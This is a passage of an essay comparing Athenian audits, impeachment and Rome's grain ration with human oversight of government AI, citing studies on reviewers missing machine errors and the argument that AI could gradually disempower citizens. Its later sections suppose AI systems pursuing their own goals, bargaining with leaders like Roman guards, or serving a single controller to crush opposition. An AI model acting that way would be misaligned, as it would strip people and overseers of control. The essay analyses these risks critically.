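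The freedmen suggest another danger, which exists even if AI systems do not seek power. Claudius's staff made him less dependent on senators, who had ambitions and allies of their own. A president with loyal AI administrators could do without civil servants who might refuse an illegal order or tell a newspaper about it. A government could copy the safer part of the Athenian arrangement by making its AI systems answer to several bodies whose members change regularly. Physical punishment would not work on AI systems, but the government could still copy the law's penalty for supervisors by dismissing citizen officials who fail to oversee them.

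### The objection to using slavery as a model

Traders had sold the public slaves away from their homes, and the city could whip them for missing a day's work. If fear of the whip kept them honest, as Green suggests, then the cruelty was part of how the system worked. Historians can study why the arrangement was stable without recommending it, but someone who calls it a good design for government leaves out what it did to the administrators.

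The comparison might also encourage bad habits. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, wrote that children who watched their parents command slaves learned to be tyrants. People who spend their lives giving orders to humanlike machines might become worse at treating one another as equals, whatever the machines feel. We don't yet have good evidence on whether this happens.

*« La Cité et ses esclaves », de Paulin Ismard*, a review of one of Ismard's later books, remarks that the legal status of robots closely resembles that of ancient slaves. Both are property that acts on an owner's behalf. The resemblance is morally troubling only if AI systems can be wronged, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether they can.

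Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems have a realistic possibility of soon being conscious or having interests that matter morally. They want developers to start assessing this now, since a mistake could harm enormous numbers of copies. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that people are too ready to see it in anything that uses language well. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are tools for which their owners should take full responsibility, and that nobody should build one to which people would owe anything. She later regretted the title, because readers could not separate the word "slaves" from its human history.

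Even if AI systems deserved protection from harm, it would not follow that they should vote. A company could make a million copies of a model in an afternoon, and if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers would win the election.

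## Audits, prosecutions and the power to stop officials

Athens checked its officials before they took office, about every five weeks while they served, and again when they left. Any citizen could accuse them at any stage. These checks applied to roughly 700 officials a year, most of them amateurs picked by lot. Modern governments usually supervise automated decisions by asking an employee to review them, but experiments show that reviewers miss many of the machine's mistakes.

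### One official's year

The ten city inspectors (*astynomoi*), who were often poor men, held a typical minor post. Five worked in the city and five in the port, according to *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens* (Pritchard 2014). They stopped people from building out over the street, made dung-collectors dump their loads well outside the walls, and removed the bodies of homeless people.

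A man chosen by lot first faced a scrutiny (*dokimasia*) in court. The *Constitution of the Athenians* lists the questions for the nine archons, the city's senior annual magistrates: who their parents and grandfathers were, where their family tombs were, and whether they treated their parents well, paid their taxes and went on campaign when called. Each man produced witnesses, and then the presiding official asked if anyone wanted to accuse him. Nobody tested whether he could do the work. After the civil war of 404 and 403, the scrutiny also became a test of loyalty. In one surviving speech, a councillor opposes a man named Philon for spending the war safely in a town across the border.

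Ten times a year, the Assembly voted on whether officials were doing their jobs well, and anyone could accuse an official at these votes. If the vote went against a general, he lost his command at once, before a jury had decided whether he was guilty, and went on trial. If the jurors acquitted him, he got it back. Between these votes, a committee of councillors checked officials' accounts, and any citizen could complain to the Council that an official was breaking the law.

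The end-of-term audit began with the official's accounts. Ten auditors examined them with the help of ten advocates, the nearest thing Athens had to state prosecutors. The official had to be present when they announced the result to a jury of 501, which could then try him. An official who had handled no public money still had to say so in writing. The politician Aeschines says that no official could go abroad or make a will until he had passed the audit.

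The audit then turned to conduct. For three days an examiner for each tribe sat in the marketplace beside the statue of the tribe's hero. Anyone with a grievance could give him a white tablet with the official's name, his own name, the offence and the penalty he thought right. If the examiner found substance in the complaint, he sent it for trial. If an inspector had torn down a householder's balcony, the householder could file a complaint even if the inspector's accounts were perfect.

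An official convicted of theft or bribery owed ten times what he had taken and lost his rights as a citizen until he paid. For a bribe of 30 drachmas he owed 300, which was 200 days' wages for a labourer who earned nine obols (1.5 drachmas) a day.

### Impeachment and unlawful decrees

A citizen could impeach a man for treason or political corruption before the Council or the Assembly without waiting for an audit. Historians know of about 130 impeachments before the people. Pritchard reports that in the fourth century an average of two of the ten generals were impeached each year, and that almost all of them were convicted. This average may be too high, because it is based on generals whose careers are known, and a famous trial made a general's name more likely to survive.

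The penalties were severe. The Athenians executed the general Ergocles for taking bribes and stealing money he had raised on campaign. They fined Timotheus, who had won many victories for them, 100 talents for accepting gifts from foreigners. He couldn't pay and died in exile.

Many leading politicians held no office and so faced no audit. But they proposed decrees, and a citizen could prosecute the proposer of any decree that broke the law. Once the accuser swore to bring the case, the decree had no force until a jury had decided. Jurors could annul the decree at any time, but they could punish the proposer only within a year of the proposal. A man convicted three times could make no more proposals.

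Historians know of 39 such cases between 415 and 322. There must have been many more, because the politician Aristophon boasted that he alone had won 75 acquittals. Speakers in these trials argued about whether a decree was wise as well as whether it was lawful, so a politician could use the procedure to attack a rival's policy.

Accusers also took a risk. In most public cases, a man who won less than a fifth of the votes paid 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring that kind of case again. With 501 jurors, he needed 101 votes to avoid this. In 330 BC Aeschines prosecuted the man who had proposed a crown for Demosthenes, won less than a fifth of the votes, and left Athens. Accusers in impeachment cases did not face the fine until about that time.

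A fine of 1,000 drachmas was about 667 days' wages for a labourer, so few poor men can have risked it. They also lacked training in public speaking. Most accusers were rich men, usually personal enemies of the accused. Pritchard points out that the auditors partly made up for this by examining every official, whether or not he had a rich enemy.

The fine did little against blackmailers, who could take money before they filed a case. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates' friends plan to bribe his way out of prison. Hansen notes that they expect a malicious prosecutor (a *sykophantes*) to threaten them for this and are confident of buying him off for a modest sum. Athens also let people prosecute *sykophantai*, and once a year the Assembly heard complaints against a few of them.

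### The generals of Arginusae

In 406 BCE eight Athenian generals defeated a Spartan fleet near the Arginusae islands, off what is now Turkey. They lost 25 ships, which would have carried about 5,000 men, and left many survivors in the water. The generals blamed a storm. The Athenians removed them from command, and six came home to face the Assembly.

Xenophon describes what followed in his *Hellenica*. The generals had time for only short speeches. With the Council's backing, a man named Callixenus then proposed a single vote on all eight. Euryptolemus, a relative of one of them, tried to indict the proposal as unlawful, which should have suspended it. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wanted. Another speaker proposed including the objectors in the same vote, and they dropped the indictment. Some members of the presiding committee refused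 to hold the vote until the crowd threatened them as well. Only Socrates, who was on the committee, still refused. The Assembly condemned all eight generals and had the six who were in Athens executed.

The Athenians soon regretted this and voted to prosecute the men who had misled them, though Callixenus escaped before his trial. Xenophon disliked the democracy, but his account shows a weakness in its procedure for stopping an unlawful vote. A citizen used the procedure correctly, but it failed because the crowd he was trying to restrain also decided whether to respect it.

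By the middle of the fourth century, the Athenians sent all impeachments to the courts, where jurors voted by secret ballot. But no one oversaw the jurors either. Philocleon boasts in *Wasps* that they never face an audit, and an innocent man they convicted could not appeal.

### Did the punishments work?

Pritchard and Hansen disagree about how much corruption Athenians tolerated. Their argument began over whether the city paid its officials in the fourth century. Pritchard estimates that more than a third of posts were full-time and shows that poor men often held them. He argues that the city must have paid these men, because Athenians punished bribery too harshly for them to have lived on bribes.

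Hansen replies that no source clearly mentions such pay and that officials had other income. Some of it was legal, such as choice portions of meat from public sacrifices, and some was illegal but tolerated. Dockyard officials apparently charged warship commanders for decent equipment, and a speaker who complained about this apologised for troubling the Assembly over so small an amount.

Politicians could make far more. When Hypereides prosecuted Demosthenes for bribery in the 320s, he told the jurors that they let generals and politicians profit in ways the law forbade, provided the money was not used against the city. He claimed that Demosthenes and Demades had each made more than 60 talents. Hansen trusts the general point because calling every gift a bribe would have helped the prosecution more, but the figure is less trustworthy because it comes from an enemy.

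Pritchard and Hansen also give conflicting evidence about officials who held on to public money. Pritchard cites Demosthenes, who says that juries convicted men for short delays in returning it. Hansen cites a dockyard inscription that lists debts from as early as 378/7, which officials recovered only between 345 and 341. One debt was for 2 talents and 4,600 drachmas, and there is no sign that the debtor paid interest or a penalty. The inscription is better evidence of what happened than a speaker's claim about how strict juries were, though it covers only one part of the administration.

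Hansen therefore seems right that enforcement was uneven. Athens could ruin a general over a gift yet go thirty years without pursuing a dockyard debt. Pritchard's evidence shows that prominent men had good reason to be afraid, but fear could make them worse at their jobs. In 413, the general Nicias refused to withdraw from the failing siege of Syracuse and lost the whole army. According to Thucydides, he expected his soldiers to accuse him of taking bribes once they were home.

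### When a person checks the machine

Governments that use algorithms often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output before officials act on it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes this as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. The policies also make faulty algorithms look safe, which allows agencies and their suppliers to avoid blame for the harm they cause. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency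 would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Recent experiments support the first criticism. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

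The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly, for the 35 questions on which some of them saw a wrong suggestion.

| Question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. There were only four easy questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Caseworkers also often rejected good advice, so those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time still averaged only 76% accuracy. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Unlike at work, they could not look anything up, but they spent only about 37 seconds on a typical question.

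Reviewers may also find a better system's mistakes harder to spot. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs showed different people whom commercial face-recognition software would wrongly match. At the loosest settings, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, reviewers missed 8.5% of its errors. At the strictest settings, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they missed 21%.

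The strict setting is still much safer overall. In ten million comparisons between strangers, software that wrongly matches one in 1,000 would make 10,000 errors, and reviewers would miss nearly 900 of them. At one in 100,000, it would make 100 errors, and reviewers would miss about 20. But reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors at the strict setting, when people had most reason to trust the software. Edakoth and colleagues hid the software's result from the reviewers. In practice, reviewers often see it, which could make them miss more errors.

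Research on judges gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that people with experience and authority do disagree with machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on algorithms in courts, cites a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, and a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. But departing from the advice doesn't always improve the decision. Another study found that a defendant's race helped to predict when judges did so.

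Most evidence on oversight comes from controlled studies of rather artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes. This evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a reviewer will catch errors just because an agency has appointed one, but it is a weaker guide to how an experienced team would do with weeks to investigate.

### What European law requires

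The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

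Knowing that chatbots make mistakes may not help a caseworker much, because the caseworker can still be unable to tell which answer is wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the responsibility on suppliers, when the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is "effective".

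When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two trained people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers did this job and made mistakes independently, both would accept a false match at the strictest setting only about 4% of the time. But each recognised only 67% of true matches, so both would confirm only 45% of them. Training should improve these figures. Without it, the rule would prevent false accusations mainly because reviewers would reject most matches, true ones included.

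The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In June the EU's member governments gave final approval to a package of changes, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Most high-risk uses, including those in benefits, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards, only one of which they had published by October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, complains that the changes mostly just postponed the rules (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

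### What separates effective from nominal review

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls nominal oversight "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking whether reviewers have been able to change outcomes. Five conditions seem to determine whether oversight is more than nominal.

Reviewers need information that the system under review did not select. Athenian auditors could compare an official's accounts with records kept by public slaves, and the examiners heard from people he had dealt with. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the principle with a simulation of errors in American food benefits. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for errors, even if the AI flagged every error it could detect. When they also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases, 25 met it, even if the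 AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect. The simulation assumed these detection rates, so it does not prove how large the benefit would be.

Overseers also need time and a task small enough to finish in it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most of the people asked to oversee an AI system that graded tests began by regrading every test themselves. This is thorough, but it would be impractical for twenty million tests.

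The power to stop an official or an AI system matters most while the facts are still in dispute. In Athens, an accuser's oath suspended a decree before anyone had proved it unlawful. If reviewers must prove that an AI system is causing harm before they can stop it, any harm continues while they investigate.

Someone must also face a penalty if the review fails. Athens penalized officials, but for many reviewers of AI decisions the safest course is to approve everything. They can be blamed personally for wrongly overriding the system, while approving its mistakes counts as following procedure. Penalties should therefore fall on the managers and suppliers who run the system, and reviewers need protection when they disagree with it in good faith.

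The last condition is that there must be a workable fallback. When Athens dismissed a general, it still had nine others. In an AI-run economy, the power to stop the AI is useless if using it means that nobody gets paid.

### A citizen jury for a benefits agency

American states already use AI to help manage benefits, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Suppose that in an AI-run economy an agency decides ten million claims a year without human staff. Citizens could approve each decision themselves, which at 45 minutes a claim would take about 5,000 people working full-time. A society without jobs could easily spare them. But if the system were right 95% of the time, they would see nineteen good decisions for every bad one, and many would probably stop looking closely.

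A jury could instead review the agency's overall record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop" and warns that people in it notice harm to individuals late. A lottery might choose sixty citizens and 1,000 decided claims every three months. Three jurors would read each file separately, without knowing what the system had decided. At 45 minutes a file, each juror would need a little over six six-hour days.

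The jurors would make mistakes too. Suppose the system got 50 of the 1,000 claims wrong and each juror misjudged 20%, which is optimistic given how the caseworkers did on difficult questions. If the jurors' errors were independent, a majority of the three would be wrong about 10% of the time. They would catch about 45 of the system's 50 mistakes but also dispute about 99 of its 950 correct decisions, so fewer than a third of their objections would be right. If they published their objections at once, the agency could truthfully reply that most were wrong, and the public might stop listening to the jurors.

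The jury would therefore need a second stage, in which it heard from the claimants in disputed cases and from rival AI advisers. It should also telephone some claimants whose claims looked correctly refused, because all three readers might agree with a bad decision if the system had left a doctor's letter out of the file.

A random sample can also miss a small group. If the system wrongly refused everyone with a rare illness, and their claims were one in every 2,000, it would harm 5,000 people a year. A sample of 1,000 claims would still have about a 61% chance of including none of theirs. One remedy, modelled on the Athenian tablets, is to let anyone complain and give the jury a second sample drawn from the complaints. AI could write millions of complaints, so the agency might have to limit each person to one at a time. Fining people for weak complaints instead would deter the poorest claimants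 first.

If the jury found a faulty rule, it should be able to suspend that rule without shutting down the agency. Existing claimants would keep receiving the amount they were last paid, and new ones would get a provisional sum. If the rule affected a tenth of new claims, a 30-day suspension would cover about 81,000 claims. At $500 each, the provisional payments would cost about $40 million. Parliament would have to set this money aside beforehand, or jurors would hesitate to suspend rules.

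A different jury should decide punishments. After Arginusae, an angry crowd decided the facts, the procedure and the sentence in a single vote. A separate jury could give the agency's director a proper hearing, and dismiss the director for hiding records or ignoring a suspension. It could also make the supplier repay several times what it had gained from a fault it concealed. Managers who promptly report honest mistakes should be punished much less. Otherwise, like Nicias, they would have a reason to keep going and hope for the best.

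The jurors would also need a check that did not punish them for their verdicts. A later jury could decide fifty of the same cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the two juries disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the system, their objections would be weak evidence that the system was making mistakes. The agency would then have a good argument for ignoring those objections, even if some of its decisions were wrong.

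## The leverage behind the vote

A jury can order an agency to suspend a rule, but the order has no effect if officials ignore it and nobody can make them obey. Rich Athenians who disliked the democracy had education and friends abroad, and they could have tried to ignore the Assembly's votes. For most of two centuries they did not, partly because the city had no army apart from its citizens.

### Why the rich obeyed

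The bluntest ancient explanation comes from the opponent of democracy who complained that nobody could hit a slave in the street. Scholars call him the Old Oligarch. His pamphlet survives among the works of Xenophon. Osborne, in *The Old Oligarch*, says there is no direct evidence of who wrote it or when, though many historians favour the 420s BCE.

The anonymous writer known as the Old Oligarch thought the Athenian constitution let the worst people do better than the best. But he conceded that the poor were right to have more than the rich, because "it is the people who man the ships" (E. S. Marchant's translation in *Constitution of the Athenians, wrongly attributed to Xenophon*). In the version in the sourcebook selection *The Old Oligarch*, he also credits the steersmen and boatswains, skilled men whom a commander could not easily replace.

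A warship needed about 170 rowers, and the fleet protected the grain ships that fed the whole city, including the rich. Rowers could also leave. Apollodorus, the politician who later tried to move the festival surplus to the army, commanded a warship in the late 360s and complained in court that his best men had deserted to captains who paid more.

Rowing cannot be the whole explanation, though. Slaves and resident foreigners rowed too, and very few of them gained a vote. Corinth had a large fleet and remained an oligarchy. Athens became a democracy after a crowd besieged a Spartan king and his Athenian allies on the Acropolis, about 25 years before it built its great navy. The fleet probably mattered most because it helped poor citizens defend rights they already had. They were used to meeting and voting together, and could do both as a crew away from home.

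### The fleet against the oligarchs, 411 BCE

In 413 BC Athens lost most of its fleet and thousands of men in Sicily. A group of oligarchs then argued that Persia would pay for the war against Sparta if Athens gave up its democracy. Their supporters murdered several opponents. In 411 they called an Assembly at Colonus, about a mile outside the walls. Men without armour had good reason to stay away, because a Spartan army was camped in Athenian territory.

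The meeting first suspended the right to prosecute anyone for an unlawful proposal, and then voted to abolish the democracy. Under the terms recorded in Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, officials would receive no pay for the rest of the war, except for the nine archons and the Council's standing committee, who would get three obols a day. Power would pass to at least 5,000 citizens, those best able to serve with their bodies or their money. In practice, 400 men ruled and never called the 5,000 together.

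According to Thucydides, the Four Hundred walked into the council chamber with hidden daggers and an escort of 120 young men. They told the councillors to leave and handed them their pay for the rest of the year on the way out. Nobody resisted. Public pay had brought these men into government, but it gave them no way to stay when an armed group ordered them out.

Many of the poorer citizens were away with the fleet at Samos, an island near the coast of what is now Turkey. Thucydides puts 82 ships there that summer. At full strength they would have carried about 16,000 men, though not all were citizens. When the sailors heard what had happened, they held their own assembly, dismissed the generals they distrusted and elected new ones. Speakers told them that the city had rebelled against the fleet, not the other way round. The sailors were the majority, they had the ships, and they could collect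 the allies' money without help from Athens.

The sailors did not overthrow the oligarchs by themselves. Some wanted to attack Piraeus immediately, but the general Alcibiades persuaded them that this would hand the eastern Aegean to Sparta. The Four Hundred fell after about four months, when they lost the island of Euboea and their own infantry turned on them. These soldiers tore down a fort at the harbour because they suspected the oligarchs meant to let the Spartans in. The next government gave power to men who could afford heavy armour and still banned pay for office. Full democracy returned in 410, after the fleet won a major victory.

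The events of 411 BC support the Old Oligarch's argument, with some qualifications. The oligarchs could not keep the men who were fighting their war out of politics, but those men needed time, good leaders and a split among their opponents to regain their political rights.

A second coup took place when Athens had almost no fleet. Sparta captured nearly all of its ships in 405, and the following year helped a group known as the Thirty take power. The Thirty chose 3,000 men to share citizenship with them, disarmed everyone else, brought in a Spartan garrison and killed about 1,500 people. Exiles, foreigners and poor citizens, some carrying home-made shields of wood or wicker, fought their way back into Piraeus. Sparta could probably have won this civil war for the Thirty, but its king decided to arrange a peace instead, and the demos recovered its rights.

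### Macedon's property requirement, 322 BCE

Athens led a Greek revolt after Alexander the Great died in 323 BC. Macedon defeated the Athenian fleet near the island of Amorgos the next summer and beat the allied army soon after. The Macedonian general Antipater then put a garrison above the harbour and restricted political rights to men with property worth at least 2,000 drachmas.

Plutarch's *Phocion* (Bernadotte Perrin's 1919 translation) says that more than 12,000 citizens lost their rights because they were poor. The manuscripts of the historian Diodorus give the number as 22,000, and he adds that about 9,000 citizens kept their rights.

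| Ancient figure | Lost their rights | Kept them | Implied total | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutarch | 12,000 | 9,000 (from Diodorus) | 21,000 | 57% |
| Diodorus | 22,000 | 9,000 | 31,000 | 71% |

Most citizens lost their vote, whichever total is correct. The first total matches the official count of 21,000 citizens from near the end of the century, so some historians think a copyist mistakenly added 10,000 to Diodorus' figure. The second fits Hansen's argument that the Council needed a citizen body of about 30,000.

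According to Plutarch, the garrison did the inhabitants no harm, but the poor who stayed seemed to suffer an undeserved wrong. He described those who left, to whom Antipater offered land in Thrace, as "like men driven from a captured city". The poor had no fleet at Samos to join this time. Their rights now depended on which Macedonian commander was winning. One restored the democracy in 318, another reimposed a property requirement in 317, and a third restored the democracy again in 307.

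Defeat in war can end any form of government, so Athens's defeat in 322 BC is not a clean test of what happens when rulers stop needing their people. But the Athenian poor still farmed, built and traded, and their work did not protect them from a ruler with his own army. This suggests that economic usefulness protects people less than those who worry about automation sometimes assume.

### Rome's grain ration

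Early Rome relied on citizen soldiers, as Athens did. According to tradition, its common people left the city in 494 BCE when the Senate wanted them to fight, and returned only after winning the right to elect tribunes to protect them. Historians doubt the details because Roman writers recorded them centuries later. By the reign of Augustus, the first emperor, long-serving professionals had replaced the citizen army. They depended on the emperor for their pay and retirement bonus.

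In 14 CE, at the start of Tiberius' reign, elections for the senior magistrates passed from the people to the Senate. Tacitus says the people only grumbled. The popular assembly survived, and the historian Cassius Dio, writing two centuries later, says candidates still appeared before it for the sake of form.

The Roman people kept their free grain for centuries after the elections ended. The state had distributed it since 58 BCE, and under Augustus about 200,000 men in the city each received roughly 33 kilograms of wheat a month. Emperors had reason to provide it, because a hungry crowd in the capital was dangerous. During a shortage in 51 CE, people surrounded Claudius in the Forum and pelted him with crusts until he escaped through a back door. He then promised to cover merchants' losses if they shipped grain in winter.

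The crowd could frighten an emperor into finding more bread, but it could not choose the next emperor, as the palace guard could. The guards had put Claudius in power ten years earlier, and he had promised them 15,000 sesterces each, about five years' pay.

Rome is therefore a closer precedent than Athens for a population that lives comfortably on public payments and has no say in government, but the comparison has limits. Bribery and street violence had damaged Roman elections long before 14 CE. The grain ration was too small to feed a family, so most of the men who received it must have had other income. Free grain continued after the emperors stopped needing the recipients' votes, but there is no sign that it caused people to lose the vote.

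### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit and colleagues turn this kind of dependence into a general argument about AI. They call the process gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them step by step, without any sudden takeover. For the state, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve their people fairly well, but nothing in the nature of government guarantees it.
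2. People influence them explicitly, by voting, and implicitly, because the state needs their taxes, their work and their willingness to follow orders.
3. AI becomes cheaper or better at these jobs. A state that keeps using people falls behind rivals that do not, so even reluctant governments automate.
4. Implicit control fades. If citizens are badly educated or refuse to cooperate, the government loses much less than it would today.
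5. Explicit control then weakens too, because taking away rights costs the government less. Ministers also rely on AI systems to advise them, draft their laws and explain what the law already is, so elections affect fewer real decisions.
6. Voters with less influence are less able to stop further automation, which returns the process to step 3.

This could happen even if every AI system is obedient and no politician plans it. Paying citizens an income would prevent poverty but could make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would gain economic influence over citizens who had lost theirs over the state.

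David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, makes a historical version of the argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argues that democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He also expects mass unemployment to make governments less tolerant of protest, because they can put up with some people blocking roads when most have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of the population could do it all day. Pensioners have used their free time to defend their benefits, but Duvenaud worries that a government facing millions of full-time campaigners would restrict their freedom instead of giving in.

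*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. Steps 3 to 6 do depend on AI continuing to take over human roles, and that could stop partway if AI proved bad at some of them. People would then have leverage only where the state still needed them, which might be in a few specialised jobs.

The historical cases support step 4 better than step 5. Rome's emperors stopped depending on citizen soldiers, and citizens later lost their elections. But the change in the army took generations and came with civil wars, so nobody can isolate its effect. Modern democracies have reduced their dependence on citizen soldiers without giving up elections. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. Both countries still needed their people's work,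 though, and their police and officials were still human.

### Armies and police that would not refuse

Automating the security forces would remove two restraints on a government. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government cannot treat its soldiers, or the people they come from, too badly, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and units can also refuse particular orders. *Liberty by Design* extends the second restraint to employees of civilian institutions.

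Refusals have sometimes changed history. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the armed forces waiting for them held back. The government fell within weeks. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the army replaced him and other units opened fire. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns did better when members of the security forces changed sides.

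Robots ordered to fire on a crowd would have no relatives in it. Surveillance could also let a government arrest organisers before a march began, so it might never have to decide whether to fire. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligent AI could defeat all opposition, even if a democracy had built the system and it did exactly what it was told. That conclusion depends on one person or group getting far ahead of everyone else. If several rival groups had similar systems, they might restrain one another, but ordinary citizens might not belong to any of them.

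### Would liberal institutions adapt?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets and democracy will survive these changes, as they survived industrialisation. In the nineteenth century, Marx saw wages falling and wealth concentrating, and predicted a crisis. Voters in industrial countries instead obtained welfare states, and governments broke up monopolies. If AI takes people's jobs, Goldstein and Salib expect a majority to demand redistribution and get it. People would then remain the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to make what people want.

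They also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the theory behind it, applied it only to states that live mainly on money from abroad. Domestic owners of AI, by contrast, could withhold their taxes or shut down production. This is a good objection to careless use of the oil evidence, but that leverage protects ordinary citizens only if they own a substantial part of the AI.

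Goldstein and Salib answer that problem with selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader of a million people has $1 billion, which could either provide clean water worth $3,000 to each person or be paid directly to supporters. If the leader needs half a million supporters, each would get only $2,000, so clean water is the better way to stay in office. If the leader needs only 1,000 officers, each could get $1 million, so paying them works better.

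In a democracy, a leader facing one very rich AI company would have a strong reason to tax or seize its wealth and share it out, because its owners would have few votes. Goldstein and Salib think this arrangement would be stable. It would be stable as long as votes decided who ruled, but the historical cases give reason to doubt that they would. Claudius needed several thousand guards more than he needed the Roman people, and he paid them accordingly. At Athens in 411 BC, power passed within a few days from a majority of voters to whoever could hold the council chamber.

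*Liberalism Forever* deals with force more directly when it discusses revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model democracy as a promise by the rich. When revolt is likely, the rich are willing to give the poor more money, but the poor know the offer will end once the danger passes. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is hard to take back. If revolt became impossible, the rich would have no reason to make the promise.

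Goldstein and Salib reply that technology could make citizens as well as governments more dangerous, since powerful weapons may become cheap. They add that AI systems might have their own goals and demand a share of the wealth, so leaders would still have to bargain with the forces that protect them. Neither reply is very comforting. If any angry citizen could kill thousands, the government would have strong reasons for total surveillance. And if AI soldiers bargained with their leaders, they would be bargaining for themselves, much as the Roman guards did.

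The argument is stronger where democracy already exists, because a would-be dictator then has to break rules that most people accept. This probably matters a lot. The Four Hundred pretended to share power with 5,000 men, and the emperors kept the popular assembly going, which suggests that both feared looking like usurpers. But the pretence also made it easier for people to accept their rule.

### Rights that people keep on paper

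Another reply is that people would not lose ownership or the power to tax just because they stopped working. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners of capital, and if they earn wages, people can tax those wages at more than 50%. It concludes that economic power may become very concentrated among humans, but humanity as a whole need not lose it.

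Legal rights are also stronger than they may seem, because AI companies depend on them too. Courts and police that enforce a company's claim to its data centres can also enforce election and tax law. The company's directors have no more physical power over a robot army than voters do, unless somebody has given them control of it. Machines that followed the law precisely could even make voters' formal power more effective, since officials would have fewer chances to obstruct a policy the public had chosen.

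Duvenaud uses the English monarchy, whose kings once governed and later became figureheads, as a warning that formal power can become empty. But the kings did not lose power just because other people became more useful. Parliament's army defeated Charles I in the 1640s, and James II fled in 1688 after a Dutch invasion and the desertion of many of his own officers. The English case is better evidence that formal power depends on who commands the army than that it fades unnoticed. If so, the most important safeguard is the chain of command over automated weapons, and citizens who do no economic work could keep their position as long as that chain held.

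Many people also have rights without any obvious means of defending them. Athenian men no longer had to serve in the military after about sixty, but they kept their votes and were a noticeable presence on juries. The city supported disabled citizens who could not earn a living. Modern democracies protect people with severe disabilities, and most gave women the vote without requiring them to fight.

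These examples count against the idea that rights always follow usefulness. People also extend rights out of affection and principle, and because anyone may become old or disabled. But each of these groups lived among other people whom the state needed. An old juror had sons and neighbours in the fleet, and a government that took away old men's votes would have angered the men who rowed its ships. In an AI-run economy the whole population would be like the old juror, but without relatives or neighbours whose work the state needed. After 322 most Athenians were in a similar position, and the 9,000 men who kept their rights did not restore them to the rest.

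### Requiring people to consent to force

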